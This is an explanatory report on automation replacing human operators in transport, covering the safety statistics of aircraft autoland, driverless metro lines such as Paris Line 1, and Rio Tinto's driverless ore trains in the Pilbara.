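*Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) reviews the history of this kind of statistical safety assessment. Howard had co-written a paper for the Board in March 1960 on how reliable automatic landing equipment would need to be.

Nobody could have proved the target by landing aircraft. As with the target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours, a test needs about three times the target interval without an accident to give 95 percent confidence:

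Landings needed = 3 × 10,000,000 = 30,000,000

By 1980 the Trident fleet had made about 50,000 automatic landings in service, about 1/600 of the number needed to show that the system met its safety target. Even if none had gone wrong, they would have shown only that the accident rate was probably below about one in 17,000. BLEU's 2,000 landings by 1958 could have shown only that it was probably below about one in 670.

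Engineers therefore split the risk into two parts that they could measure or calculate. One was ordinary scatter, in which the aircraft lands too short, too long or too far to one side even though nothing has failed. The FAA currently allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, and the same chance of touching down more than 2,700 feet past it. The same limit applies to landing with the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centerline, which leaves 5 feet to spare on a runway 150 feet wide. These limits can be looser than the British target because many landings outside them would not kill anybody.

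Suppose, for illustration, that the outer wheels are 15 feet from the middle of the aircraft, so the middle may be up to 55 feet off the centerline. If the errors follow a bell curve, one of them will exceed 4.9 standard deviations about once in a million landings:

Largest acceptable standard deviation = 55 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 11 feet

A hundred landings are enough to measure the standard deviation of deviations from the centerline to within about 14 percent. If those deviations follow a bell curve, a modest test program can support a claim about one landing in a million. The bell curve is the weak point, because nobody has data that far from the centerline and landings hit by a freak gust may not fit it.

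Simulation filled some of this gap. By 1967 the VC10, a long-range airliner flown by the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), had made over 150 automatic touchdowns. Then the third aircraft in the tests turned out to flare for too long and land well down the runway, and the engineers had to reprogram the flare computer to tolerate differences between individual aircraft. In 1968 and 1969 they ran the system many times on ground rigs and simulators and used flights to check the predictions. Lumsden writes that they had to improve their mathematical models of turbulence and of noise in the ILS beam before the predictions matched the flights.

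The other part of the risk was equipment failure, where duplication made an enormous difference. The FAA counts the exposure of a fail-operational system from 200 feet down to touchdown, which takes roughly 20 seconds. Take an invented autopilot that fails once every 1,000 hours, or 3,600,000 seconds:

Chance that one autopilot fails in those 20 seconds = 20 ÷ 3,600,000 = 1 in 180,000

Chance that two independent autopilots both fail = 1 in 180,000 × 180,000 ≈ 1 in 32 billion

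If every failure were fatal, the single autopilot would be more than fifty times too dangerous. To meet the target alone, it would have to run for about 55,000 hours between failures, or more than six years of continuous use. Two autopilots of very ordinary quality would easily meet the target together. The Trident had three channels, and the system disconnected any channel that disagreed with the other two. The VC10 had two, each with its own monitor, and a fault in the first was supposed to hand control to the second.

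The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and on the VC10 they often were not. Its second channel was frequently a little out of step with the first, and the jolt of the changeover made the second disconnect as well. The VC10 and the Trident also both suffered from nuisance disconnects, in which the autopilot dropped out for no good reason. Engineers cured these on the Trident by allowing some slack in the switches that compared the channels. The VC10's disconnect rate never became acceptable for Category III, a gap in capability that the accuracy figures did not show.

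In March 1963 The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* argued that radio beams and autopilots had reduced the danger so far that airlines should "steel themselves" to accept the rest. The later trouble with disconnects makes this advice look rash. The regulator does not seem to have been obstructive. In *Autolanding and Safety*, Mayes (1968), writing from Smiths Industries, which made the Trident's system, explained that the British requirements for blind landing still existed only as technical notes and working drafts. He said this was because the Board was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. The makers had a target to design to, and could argue about how to meet it.

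American officials were more skeptical at first and preferred to give pilots better aids while leaving them in control. In 1961 the FAA sent a DC-7 to Britain for BLEU to equip, and the agency came to favor automatic landing after testing the aircraft there and at Atlantic City. This was more than ten years before the Trident's Category III approval, so American doubts can explain little of the delay.

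### Why most landings are still by hand

Pilots and aviation writers usually say that about one landing in a hundred is automatic. This is a rule of thumb, not a count, and the share must vary a lot between airlines and seasons. Rules allow automatic landings in clear weather when the aircraft, runway and crew qualify, but pilots seldom make them, mostly for practical reasons.

One reason pilots still land most flights is that autoland needs a clean radio beam, and aircraft on the ground reflect and distort the localizer signal. In low visibility, controllers keep aircraft and vehicles out of a protected area and hold each arrival back until the aircraft ahead is well clear of it. When fog settled on Heathrow for days in December 2006, landings fell from about 60 an hour to 30. Most airlines there had aircraft that could land automatically, but the extra spacing limited how many could land.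 In good weather, a busy airport would lose a lot of capacity by protecting the beam for every arrival, and pilots can see the runway anyway. A crew practicing autoland in good weather therefore has to be ready for a distorted beam.

Wind is a more fundamental limit. A Boeing 747-400 may land automatically in crosswinds of up to 25 knots, headwinds up to 25 and tailwinds up to 10, but with one engine out the crosswind limit drops to five. Designers limited how quickly these systems respond, which suits the still air in which fog forms but works badly in gusts. BOAC's VC10s could land automatically in winds of up to 25 knots, which covered more than 98 percent of the winds at Heathrow. The remaining 2 percent would amount to about a week a year, and pilots who landed only on those days would get little practice for them. Autoland is better than people in fog but worse in gusty crosswinds,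 so it has never reached a capability date, as defined, for all landings.

Many runways also lack the equipment. When British Airways became the first customer for the Boeing 757, a senior Boeing executive reportedly could not see why it cared about Category III, since only two or three runways in North America allowed its full use. British Airways had twelve such runways on its domestic network. Fog in North America also came with wind or snow more often, which ruled out the early systems in any case. Airlines also have to train crews and keep them current. In 1969 BOAC planned to have all its co-pilots and half its captains trained for Category II by the start of 1970. It asked its pilots to use autoland in good weather to build confidence, but the results were mixed because the system sometimes behaved erratically.

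The saving was small as well, since an airline that lands automatically still pays both pilots. Its only gain is fewer diversions and cancellations, and how many depends on how often its airports have fog. BEA flew to foggy European cities, and its Tridents had landed automatically more than 50,000 times by 1980. BOAC flew largely to Africa, Asia and North America, where fog mattered less. Its VC10s had made about 3,500 automatic landings when British Airways, formed from the two airlines, gave up on the system. Lumsden dates the decision to 1973 and thinks low use on those routes was almost certainly one of the main reasons, alongside the disconnects and the cost of maintenance. The two fleets had the same regulator and much the same pilots' culture, so distrust is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

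Manual landing improved as well. Head-up displays project guidance onto a glass plate in front of the pilot, who can then fly by hand with very little visible outside. Alaska Airlines landed a passenger jet this way in Category III fog in 1989. The FAA now applies the same touchdown limits whether an autopilot or a pilot using this guidance lands the aircraft. European regulators resisted for a while because they trusted fully automatic systems more.

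Crews may not land an airliner by eye alone in Category III conditions, such as dense fog. They must use an approved automatic system or approved guidance for landing by hand. If the aircraft has no such guidance, the autopilot must land it or the crew must go somewhere else. Aviation rules require automation when it is clearly better and let pilots choose in other conditions.

### The second pilot and the empty cockpit

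Landing is a small part of an airline crew's work, and the case for removing a pilot depends on the rest. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, so a long flight that now carries three pilots might need only two. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on this and on flying with a single pilot throughout, and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

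They were concerned mainly about leaving one pilot alone at the controls while the other slept, not about touchdown accuracy. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and a colleague woken in an emergency would be groggy for some minutes. Two pilots also check each other's actions, and a pilot flying alone would have nobody to catch mistakes. Pilots' unions, which have an obvious interest in the outcome, campaigned against the idea. Still, the problems are specific, and a manufacturer could in principle solve them with better monitoring of the pilot and more capable automation. For now, the second pilot seems to be needed more because the automation is not capable enough than because of labor agreements.

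Automatic landing has gone further in small aircraft, because many of them fly with one pilot and passengers who cannot fly. Garmin, an avionics company, developed an emergency autoland for them, and in 2020 US regulators certified it on the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop. A passenger presses a guarded red button, or the system starts by itself when it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on the weather, wind, runway and remaining fuel, flies there, announces the planned landing by radio, lands, and stops the aircraft. Because it doesn't need an ILS beam, it could choose from more than 9,000 runways.

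The regulator could accept Garmin's emergency landing system with far less evidence than an airliner needs. Garmin's tests from 2014 included 329 landings in one Cessna and another 300 in other aircraft. If all of them succeeded, they would show a failure rate below about 1 in 210. A rate near that limit would be unacceptable for an airline, but an aircraft with nobody able to fly it will almost certainly crash without the system. The permission covers only that emergency, so an owner may not use the system to replace the pilot on an ordinary flight.

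Its first known use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system took control, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and shut down the engines. The aircraft's operator later said that the two pilots on board had not been incapacitated. They had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system engaged while they watched it, ready to take over.

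## Driverless metro lines

It is easier to take the driver off a metro train than the pilot out of an airliner, because a train can deal with most faults by stopping and nobody else uses its track. Some metro trains have run without staff on board since the 1980s, but lines built to run this way made up only about a tenth of the world's metro length at the end of 2023, and nearly all of them were new. Cities with old metros have mostly kept their drivers, often on trains that have run automatically for decades.

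### What has to replace the driver

The Grades of Automation classify trains by who or what starts and stops them, closes the doors, and takes charge when something goes wrong. The table below follows the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), a trade body. The examples come from Shinde and Marinov's *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources*.

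| Grade | Starting and stopping | Doors | When something goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver | Street trams |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver | Tyne and Wear Metro |
| GoA 2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver | Paris Line 3 |
| GoA 3 | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA 4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, with staff in a control center | Dubai Metro |

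Automatic train protection stops a train that is going too fast or too far, whoever is driving. On most recent lines, each train reports its position by radio to a computer beside the track, which replies with the point the train must not pass. Brodeo (2016), in *Automation in urban public transportation*, a presentation by a rail expert at the Paris operator RATP, describes how the equipment on board then sets the highest safe speed. Take a train at 60 kilometers an hour, or 16.7 meters a second, whose emergency brakes slow it by 1 meter per second every second:

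Stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 16.7² ÷ 2 ≈ 139 meters

If the limit is closer than that distance plus a margin, the brakes come on. Within this protection, automatic driving starts the train, controls its speed, and stops it at the right place along the platform.

A driver also watches the track. Unattended lines don't need a lookout because they keep people and vehicles off the track, which a railway with level crossings cannot easily do. People can most easily get onto the track at stations. UITP found that in 2018, 77 percent of stations on automated lines had platform screen doors, which open only when a train is in place. The usual alternative is sensors that stop trains when somebody falls onto the track.

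The driver's hardest job to replace is handling a train that has stopped where it should not. Shinde and Marinov's review of earlier research describes drivers resetting emergency handles, dealing with faulty doors, reporting trespassers, and leading passengers out after an accident. Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* lists the substitutes on an unattended line, including cameras and an alarm in every car, a loudspeaker link from the control room, and a quick way of getting staff to the train. If a passenger sounds the alarm between stations, the train continues to the next station, where help can reach it.

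Brodeo puts a well-trained operator's error rate at one per 10,000 hours and the automatic system's at less than one per billion. The comparison overstates the automatic system's advantage, because automatic protection already catches many of a driver's dangerous mistakes and the second figure is a design target, not a measured rate. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off backward from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the safety system did not detect that the train was going the wrong way. The line's operator put drivers back on the trains for much of that summer.

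### Automatic trains that kept their drivers

London's Victoria line opened in September 1968 with trains that drove themselves. The driver closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train ran to the next station and stopped, following coded signals in the rails. London Transport had been testing the system on a branch of the Central line since 1964. Automation let the line run without guards, but the driver stayed to handle the doors and any emergency.

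In January 1962, New York's transit authority began running an automatic train on the 42nd Street shuttle, a line of less than half a mile between Times Square and Grand Central. The Transport Workers Union had fought the plan, and the authority agreed to keep a motorman on board, although he had nothing to do unless the equipment failed. In April 1964 a fire at Grand Central destroyed the train, and the authority did not replace it. By the usual account, a motorman on another track saw the smoke and backed his train out of the station.

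A labor agreement clearly kept a person on board the shuttle, but the case is weak evidence that the agreement delayed driverless operation. The system could drive the train but could not do the rest of the driver's job. The train ran back and forth on one short track and had no platform doors or cameras to help a control room deal with trouble. RATP was in a similar position in Paris, where it first tested automatic driving in 1952. By 1979 about 90 percent of the metro had it, with staff still aboard, according to RATP Group's *Automated metros* (2026).

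Three early driverless metros ran short trains on new, purpose-built track. Kobe, in Japan, opened a line to an artificial island in February 1981. Lille, in northern France, followed in 1983 with small two-car trains and platform doors. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which used track sensors instead of platform doors, began carrying passengers in December 1985 and started regular service in January 1986. These lines showed that unattended running was possible in the early 1980s, but not that it would suit the crowds of a large metro. Evidence for that came in 1998, when RATP opened Line 14 in Paris, which it describes as the first high-capacity line with no staff on board.

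### How far unattended lines have spread

The world's driverless metro network grew slowly at first and then quickly. Railway Technology reported in 2018 that the first 500 kilometers had taken 29 years and the next 500 only eight, and that no city with an automated metro line had ever gone back to a conventional one. UITP has since revised its figures slightly, but they still show growth speeding up. Its *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) lists 497 kilometers in 2010, 1,133 in 2019 and 2,012 in 2022, so the second thousand took about three years.

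Counts for the end of 2023 differ. The same UITP brief gives 2,279 kilometers, or 11 percent of the world's metro length. Rolling Stock World reports a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found 1,686 kilometers in 2023, or 9 percent. These percentages imply total metro lengths of roughly 20,500 and 18,700 kilometers, so the studies probably defined "metro" differently. The brief includes monorails and airport-style people movers. Either figure may include lines whose trains carry attendants, because UITP classifies lines by their design.

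How accurate the forecasts were depends on which count is used. Brodeo's slides, which draw on UITP data, projected 2,328 kilometers of driverless lines by 2025. By UITP's own count, the world had nearly reached that total two years early, while by Roland Berger's count it was more than a quarter short. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international subsidiary, RATP Dev, gives a total of more than 2,300 kilometers, but that figure comes from a February 2024 market analysis and doesn't include lines opened afterward. The study's own map for 2025 adds up to about 2,375 kilometers, 1,000 of them in China, so the projection for 2025 was about right.

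UITP's next forecast was too optimistic. In its 2018 report it expected another 2,000 kilometers within five years and got about 1,250. It also predicted that by 2022 nearly half of the metro length in planning and construction would be fully automated. What opened can be worked out from its later figures:

New metro length, 2021 to 2023 = 20,453 − 17,292 = 3,161 kilometers

New GoA 4 length, 2021 to 2023 = 2,279 − 1,277 = 1,002 kilometers

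GoA 4 share = 1,002 ÷ 3,161 ≈ 32 percent

About two-thirds of the new line length was still built for trains with staff. Suppliers and operators often call driverless operation the standard for new lines, which is a little premature.

### Converting Paris Line 1

Line 1 is the oldest line in Paris, opened in 1900, and among the busiest, with about 750,000 passengers a day. RATP began studying its conversion in January 2003, and the board approved it in April 2004. *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012), written by the project's director, explains why RATP chose this line. People on the track and passengers blocking the doors caused 72 percent of its delays, and platform doors would prevent much of that. Line 1 was also the only line where all the control equipment was wearing out at the same time, so RATP would not have to scrap anything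 it had not yet paid off. The trains dated only from 1997, but RATP could move them to Line 4, which needed new trains.

Platform doors were the hardest part of the construction. The platforms were a century old and had not been designed to carry doors. RATP tested three types on Line 13 in 2006 and chose half-height doors, which were easier to fit. Crews had about three hours a night to work. They strengthened the platforms, closed each station for a weekend while the concrete dried, and then installed about three doors a night, so a station took ten to fourteen days. Drivers still ran the old trains and had to stop accurately enough to line up with the new doors, so RATP sent people to London's Jubilee line to see how drivers there did it.

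Curved platforms revealed an easily overlooked part of the driver's job, which is watching the gap that opens between the train and the platform edge. A passenger could fall into the gap or get trapped between the train doors and the platform doors, and Churchill notes that on a conventional line the driver watches for both risks. RATP fitted a rubber-toothed step below the platform edge, a bar that lets a trapped passenger unlock the doors, and laser sensors at the ends of the platforms at Bastille, where the gaps were widest. Line 14 had shown that most of the system worked, but its builders had straight track and never faced this problem on the same scale.

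The first eight automatic trains on Paris Metro line 1 began carrying passengers on 3 November 2011, mixed in with trains that had drivers. RATP Group gives 2012 as the year of full automation, but RATP's *Metro line 1*, a history of the line, dates the end of the changeover to 16 February 2013, almost nine years after the board approved it. The works forced about 0.7 percent of passengers to change their journeys. RATP calls this the first conversion of an existing line "on this scale" without "major" disruption. Nuremberg had already converted a line by 2009, according to UITP, so RATP's claim holds only if that conversion was smaller or caused major disruption.

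About 250 drivers worked on Line 1. RATP started explaining its plans to staff and unions in 2002, signed a first agreement in July 2004, and signed two more in December 2007, one of them on driving jobs. Drivers could transfer to another line, stay until the changeover and then retire, or retrain for more senior work in the control center or stations. Night work started only in autumn 2007, so the talks ran alongside the design and purchasing and probably delayed the project very little. RATP could offer these terms because it had many other lines that needed drivers.

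Rail Engineer puts the cost at €600 million, of which €400 million went on trains, €150 million on control and telecommunications, and the rest on platform doors. Suppose, for illustration, that each driver cost €60,000 a year:

Drivers' pay = 250 × €60,000 = €15 million a year

Payback on the whole cost = €600 million ÷ €15 million = 40 years

Payback without the trains = €200 million ÷ €15 million ≈ 13 years

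According to Brodeo, RATP expected to recover its investment within 15 years through savings on energy, maintenance and staff. That looks plausible if Line 4 needed new trains anyway, but very hard to achieve if RATP had bought them only to get rid of drivers. Line 4's conversion took about ten years and €480 million and finished in December 2023, according to Trackopedia's *Full automation of Paris metro line 4 completed*.

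The length of Line 1's delay depends on what counts as evidence that it could run unattended. If Line 14 showed in 1998 that a busy line could do so, the lag was about 15 years, most of it spent on the conversion. If the evidence must also cover curved stations and century-old platforms, the capability dates from around 2011 and there was hardly any lag.

### London's driverless trains

London has had automatic trains since the 1960s but has never removed the drivers from a Tube line. As mayor, Boris Johnson promised driverless trains in 2012, and two years later Transport for London (TfL) presented a design for new deep-level trains that could eventually run without a driver. In 2020, when the pandemic had wiped out TfL's fare income, Johnson was prime minister and wanted to make driverless trains a condition of government support. The June 2021 funding agreement committed TfL to work with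 the government on the case for them, starting with the Waterloo & City and Piccadilly lines. The new Piccadilly line trains still have driver's cabs.

TfL's main objection is that conversion would cost far more than it would save. Press reports in 2020 put its estimate at about £7 billion, or about £17 million a kilometer if that covered the whole Tube, roughly 400 kilometers. The 16.6-kilometer Line 1 cost €36 million a kilometer with its trains and €12 million without them, so the estimate does not look inflated. TfL also points to the deep tunnels, which fit closely around the trains and have no walkway, so passengers on a stranded train have to leave through the end and walk along the track. After Line 1, Rail Engineer judged that London's shallower lines resembled the Paris metro but that the deep ones "would need careful thought".

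The drivers' unions, ASLEF and the RMT, argue that passengers need a trained person on board in a fire, a breakdown or an attack. They have threatened to strike over driverless trains, which they believe politicians want mainly to weaken the unions. Johnson gave them some reason to think so when he said in 2020 that London should stop being a prisoner of the unions. The unions clearly also want to protect jobs, but on the deep lines their safety argument is largely the same as TfL's.

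The shallower lines are a better test of union resistance, since their tunnels are less of an obstacle. TfL bought a complete new fleet for them between 2010 and 2017, with cabs, and then began replacing the signals. Those trains should last for decades, so TfL has passed the point at which RATP found conversion affordable. The unions might have blocked a conversion then, but TfL never proposed one, so London's record can't be used to establish what they would have accepted.

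GoA 3, an intermediate step, replaces the driver with an attendant. Eric Peissel of the engineering firm WSP, quoted by RATP Dev, recommends it for some old lines because it avoids the cost of platform doors. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, already works this way. GoA 3 would not deliver what most of its political supporters want, because attendants must still be paid and can still strike, as Docklands staff have done.

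### Why new lines convert more easily than old ones

The designers of a new line can include platform doors, straight platforms and evacuation routes from the start, and the city has no existing drivers to reassign. On an old line, workers must install most of the same equipment during the few hours when no trains run. In its 2018 report, UITP expected conversions to supply only about 7 percent of the growth in driverless lines over the following decade, and attributed this to the difficulty of working on a line in use. It added that replacing the signals on an old line is hard even when the drivers are staying.

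The timing of a driverless conversion matters as much as its difficulty. International Railway Journal reports UITP's view that a conversion can pay for itself within a decade if it happens when the old equipment reaches the end of its life. UITP counted more than 140 lines from the 1970s and 1980s that were reaching that point. A city that misses this opportunity has to scrap equipment that still works or wait for the next renewal, perhaps thirty or forty years later.

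Resistance probably adds to the delay mainly by making owners less willing to start. Passengers seem to be a minor factor, although an American consultant interviewed for the RATP Dev study thought riders in the United States could feel uneasy without staff around. Organized drivers matter more, and a city with few other lines would find it harder to offer them the terms that RATP did. But conversion is slow even when the operator has its drivers' agreement, experience and public support. Railway Gazette reports that RATP has ordered the equipment to make Line 13 driverless. RATP expects to finish by 2035, when 11 of the 16 lines it plans to run in Paris will still have a driver in the cab.

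## Mainline trains: one driverless freight railway and many with drivers

Since 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto has run ore trains with nobody on board across the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia. Its railway appears to be the only long-distance one that routinely runs trains this way. Passenger and general freight railways still put a driver on almost every train, even when the train controls its own speed. Unlike a metro, a mainline railway cannot keep everything else off its tracks.

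### Why open track is harder

Mainline tracks cross roads and run for hundreds of kilometers through towns, farms and forests. Cars get stuck on level crossings, people take shortcuts along the line, and trees fall across it. Signals show whether another train is ahead, but they usually give no warning of a cow or a person.

Long stopping distances make it difficult to automate the lookout. Suppose a mainline train could brake as hard as the metro train in the earlier example, losing 1 meter per second every second:

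Stopping distance at 40 kilometers an hour = 11.1² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 62 meters

Stopping distance at 160 kilometers an hour = 44.4² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 990 meters

For a train to stop in time at the higher speed, its camera would have to recognize a person nearly a kilometer away, in the dark and around bends. Heavy freight trains brake more gently and need even more room. But drivers can't always react fast enough at high speed either, according to a Deutsche Bahn developer quoted in MVPro Media's *Automated rail on the horizon*. A machine could therefore be as safe as a driver without seeing a kilometer ahead. It would still have to do what drivers can do, such as sounding the horn, braking early enough to make a collision less severe, and telling the control center what happened.

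Drivers also prepare and test the train before departure. On the way, they respond to warnings of overheated axles or loose equipment. If the train breaks down, they climb out, look for the fault, and often get it moving again. On passenger trains, they handle doors and evacuations much as metro drivers do.

Divided ownership also makes main lines harder to automate. A metro operator usually controls the track, trains and signals, so it can replace them together. On a main line, several companies may run express, local and freight trains on track that none of them owns, and a train that crosses a border may meet a different signaling system. Equipment on one company's trains may be useless until the track's owner installs matching equipment.

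### How Rio Tinto replaced the driver

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system covers about 1,700 kilometers of track between 16 mines and four ports. A typical train is 2.4 kilometers long and carries about 28,000 tonnes of ore. The network has 42 public level crossings and 61 private ones that farms and public services use.

Jackson, who interviewed Rio Tinto's Shaun Robertson for Railway Gazette International in 2019, describes how a trip starts. A driver prepares the train, contacts the control center in Perth and switches the locomotive to automatic. The driver gets out and turns on automatic driving with an outside switch. Blue lights on the roof warn anyone nearby that the train is driving itself. The control system sends the train off when the route is ready, using the European Train Control System (ETCS), a signaling standard for radioing each train how far it may go. A computer on board works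 the throttle and brakes.

Sensors beside the track do much of the watching for obstacles. If something blocks a crossing that has obstacle detection, the signaling system shortens the distance the approaching train may travel so that it stops before the crossing. Elsewhere, a detector on the locomotive registers a collision, and a controller watches the recorded video before deciding whether the train may continue. Rio Tinto therefore did not need to build a machine that could spot a cow on open track and stop in time, and a driver could rarely have stopped a 28,000-tonne train in time either.

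Other detectors check for mechanical trouble, as drivers once did. A train stops by itself if something is dragging underneath it, and slows to 40 kilometers an hour if an axle overheats. Some former drivers work in response teams around the network. These teams go to stopped trains, make small repairs, and drive the trains manually if necessary. Drivers still run trains in the ports and coastal yards, take trains through the loading stations at two mines, and help push trains up steep grades from three mines.

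### From first trial to routine running

Rio Tinto had considered automation since the 1990s, and it ran studies and a first trial in 2006 and 2007. Rail Express' *Rio Tinto AutoHaul trains* traces the program to the company's "Mine of the Future" initiative of 2008. The recession then put the work on hold. Rio Tinto finished a full feasibility study in 2011 and hired Ansaldo STS, a signaling company now owned by Hitachi, in 2012.

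Much of the work that followed had little to do with automatic driving. In 2013 and 2014 Rio Tinto fitted new electronically controlled brakes to 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons while production rose by about a third. In 2014 it began installing the ETCS signaling on top of the old system, and a switch in the cab let drivers choose between the two, so the railway could stay open throughout. The new signaling was ready by 2016.

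In early 2017 Rio Tinto's trains began to drive themselves with a driver on board. At the end of that year a train completed a 100-kilometer pilot run with nobody on board. By the spring of 2018, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio gets accreditation for AutoHaul*, trains were running in automatic mode for about 65 percent of the distance they covered. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* attributes the project's delays to software problems and says its budget had grown to more than $1 billion by March 2018, although Rio Tinto and the state government still put it at $940 million.

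Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator accredited the system in May 2018 (Rio Tinto, 2018). On 10 July a train made the first driverless delivery, traveling 280 kilometers from Tom Price to the port of Cape Lambert. By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trains were running unattended. The other six had too little working life left to justify converting them.

As with automatic landing, test mileage alone could not have shown that the trains were safe without drivers. By May 2018, trains had covered just over three million kilometers in automatic mode, nearly all with a driver ready to step in. Even with no serious accidents over that distance, the true rate could still have been one per million kilometers, or about eight a year at Rio Tinto's usual mileage.

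Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, called the regulator's approval one of the biggest challenges, according to the National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. Independent assessors in Australia, France, Italy and England had to sign off on the system's safety, and Rio Tinto took the regulator's staff on test runs during development. Costa was describing his own project, and he doesn't say that the regulator delayed a finished system. The dates suggest it didn't, because the accreditation came only a few months after the 100-kilometer run and the railway began using it within two months.

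If that run marks the earliest plausible capability date, the two counts are:

Loose count = 2019 − 2007 = 12 years

Strict count = early 2019 − end of 2017 ≈ 1 year

Most of the twelve years went on building the railway that AutoHaul needed, or on waiting out the recession.

### Why it suited this railway

Rio Tinto runs the mines, tracks and trains and owns the ore, so it could pay for new signaling in one part of the business and save money in another. Its trains carry no passengers, so nobody is stranded when one stops. Few people live near the track, and the controllers know every train on the line. The regulator still had to consider the public at the crossings, but the company could upgrade the crossings one at a time.

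The savings were also unusually large. Rio Tinto gave the average round trip as about 40 hours, while a driver's shift lasts 12:

Drivers needed per round trip = 40 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.3, so at least four

Each change of driver meant stopping the train and taking the next driver to it by car across the desert. Rio Tinto used to cover 1.5 million kilometers of road a year this way, according to Sneider's 2023 Progressive Railroading report on a webinar by two company officials. Robertson considered the end of those car journeys the project's biggest safety gain. The trains also became more punctual. On a section that takes about 25 minutes, drivers' times had typically varied by five minutes either way, while the automatic trains vary by 30 seconds.

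The $940 million comes to about $550,000 per kilometer of track. Converting Line 1 in Paris cost about €6 million per kilometer of track, excluding trains, but the Pilbara needed no platform doors and its crews were not limited to working three hours a night.

Rio Tinto's drivers at first doubted that the system would work and worried about their jobs. The company started consulting them and their unions after the 2011 study, presenting AutoHaul as a way to carry more ore rather than cut staff. It also put drivers and train controllers on a team that helped find faults and prepared their colleagues. Costa said the intention was for nobody to lose a job, though some drivers in an aging workforce left as the work changed. Those who stayed have had to learn to repair the system while keeping up their manual driving. All of this comes from Rio Tinto's own managers, who may understate the opposition.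 But driverless running rose steeply after July 2018, so the drivers are unlikely to have held it up for long.

### The record since 2018

By 2023 AutoHaul had covered more than 33 million kilometers, and more than 98 percent of its trips had reached their destination, including trips that an incident had interrupted. If an average one-way trip is 400 kilometers, the remaining share would still be a lot of trains:

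Trips = 33,000,000 ÷ 400 ≈ 82,500

Trips that did not arrive = up to 2 percent × 82,500 = up to 1,650

Over about five years, that is up to one a day. An ore railway can tolerate this because a response team can drive out to the train and deal with it. A passenger railway with the same record would regularly have to rescue people from trains with no staff on board.

The railway has also had accidents. MQ World lists derailments in June 2023, February 2024 and May 2024, none of which injured anyone. *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed* describes a derailment of about 30 wagons near the port of Dampier, apparently the first of these. After the February derailment, a Rio Tinto manager said that AutoHaul had worked as it should. That may be right, since a broken rail or wheel can derail a train whether or not it has a driver.

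The collision in May 2024 is harder to discount. According to Reuters' *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* (2024), Rio Tinto said an autonomous train had run into stationary wagons loaded with ore. The regulator's spokesman gave a different account, in which a recovery train reportedly hit the broken-down ore train it had gone to fetch. He said investigators were looking at the signaling and whether it had been obeyed. Rio Tinto said nobody had been nearby, but a critic quoted in QMEB's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry* called this untrue.

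Three derailments in a year is a much worse record than three in about 40 million kilometers since 2018 would be. Either way, we can't tell whether AutoHaul is safer than drivers without the accident rate on the same tracks before 2018. The fall in road travel probably made the whole operation safer for staff, even if the trains derail as often as before.

### Automatic driving with a driver in the cab

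Passenger railways have automated driving but still employ drivers. Since 2018, Thameslink trains have been able to drive themselves through the busy tunnels under central London, using ETCS. The driver does much the same job as on the Victoria line, which had automatic trains fifty years earlier. Automation came later to main lines because it needed signaling that could direct an automatic train and work alongside ordinary traffic. The financial benefit was also smaller than on a driverless line because the railway still had to pay the driver.

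The Waldenburg Railway became the first Swiss line to adopt this arrangement (Higgins, 2026, *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains*). The line is only 13 kilometers long, and the railway had already modernized the track, trains and signals. A driver authorizes each departure and supervises the trip. By the end of 2026 the railway also plans to move trains around its new depot with nobody on board.

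Japan has gone a little further. On the Kashii Line, a suburban route with level crossings, the operator JR Kyushu has replaced the licensed driver with an attendant who sits in the front cab, watches the track and can stop the train.

Other projects described as driverless are not mainline services or have not opened yet. In Michigan, a mining company runs six-car trains of self-powered wagons from a limestone mine to a port. FreightWaves' *Shippers told autonomous technology could lure freight from trucks to rail* reports that the line crosses roads but does not connect to the national network, so federal railroad rules do not apply. The mining company calls this "supervised autonomy", because workers nearby dispatch and unload the trains from a tablet. In Denmark, the state railway has agreed to buy 226 driverless trains for Copenhagen's suburban network. Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler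 Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) gives 2033 as the target for full driverless operation. Those trains have their own tracks, so the network is more like a large metro than a mixed-traffic railway.

### What the European trials have shown

R2DATO, a program of the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, aims to make fully driverless trains possible on main lines by 2030. More than 50 organizations took part, according to AŽD's *Czech Republic at the Centre of European Rail Innovation*, and the project closed with a conference in Prague in June 2026. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) presents its demonstration of driverless functions on a Czech regional line. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Europe's Rail, 2026) covers a smaller task led by Dutch Railways, parking a train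 and bringing it to the station unattended.

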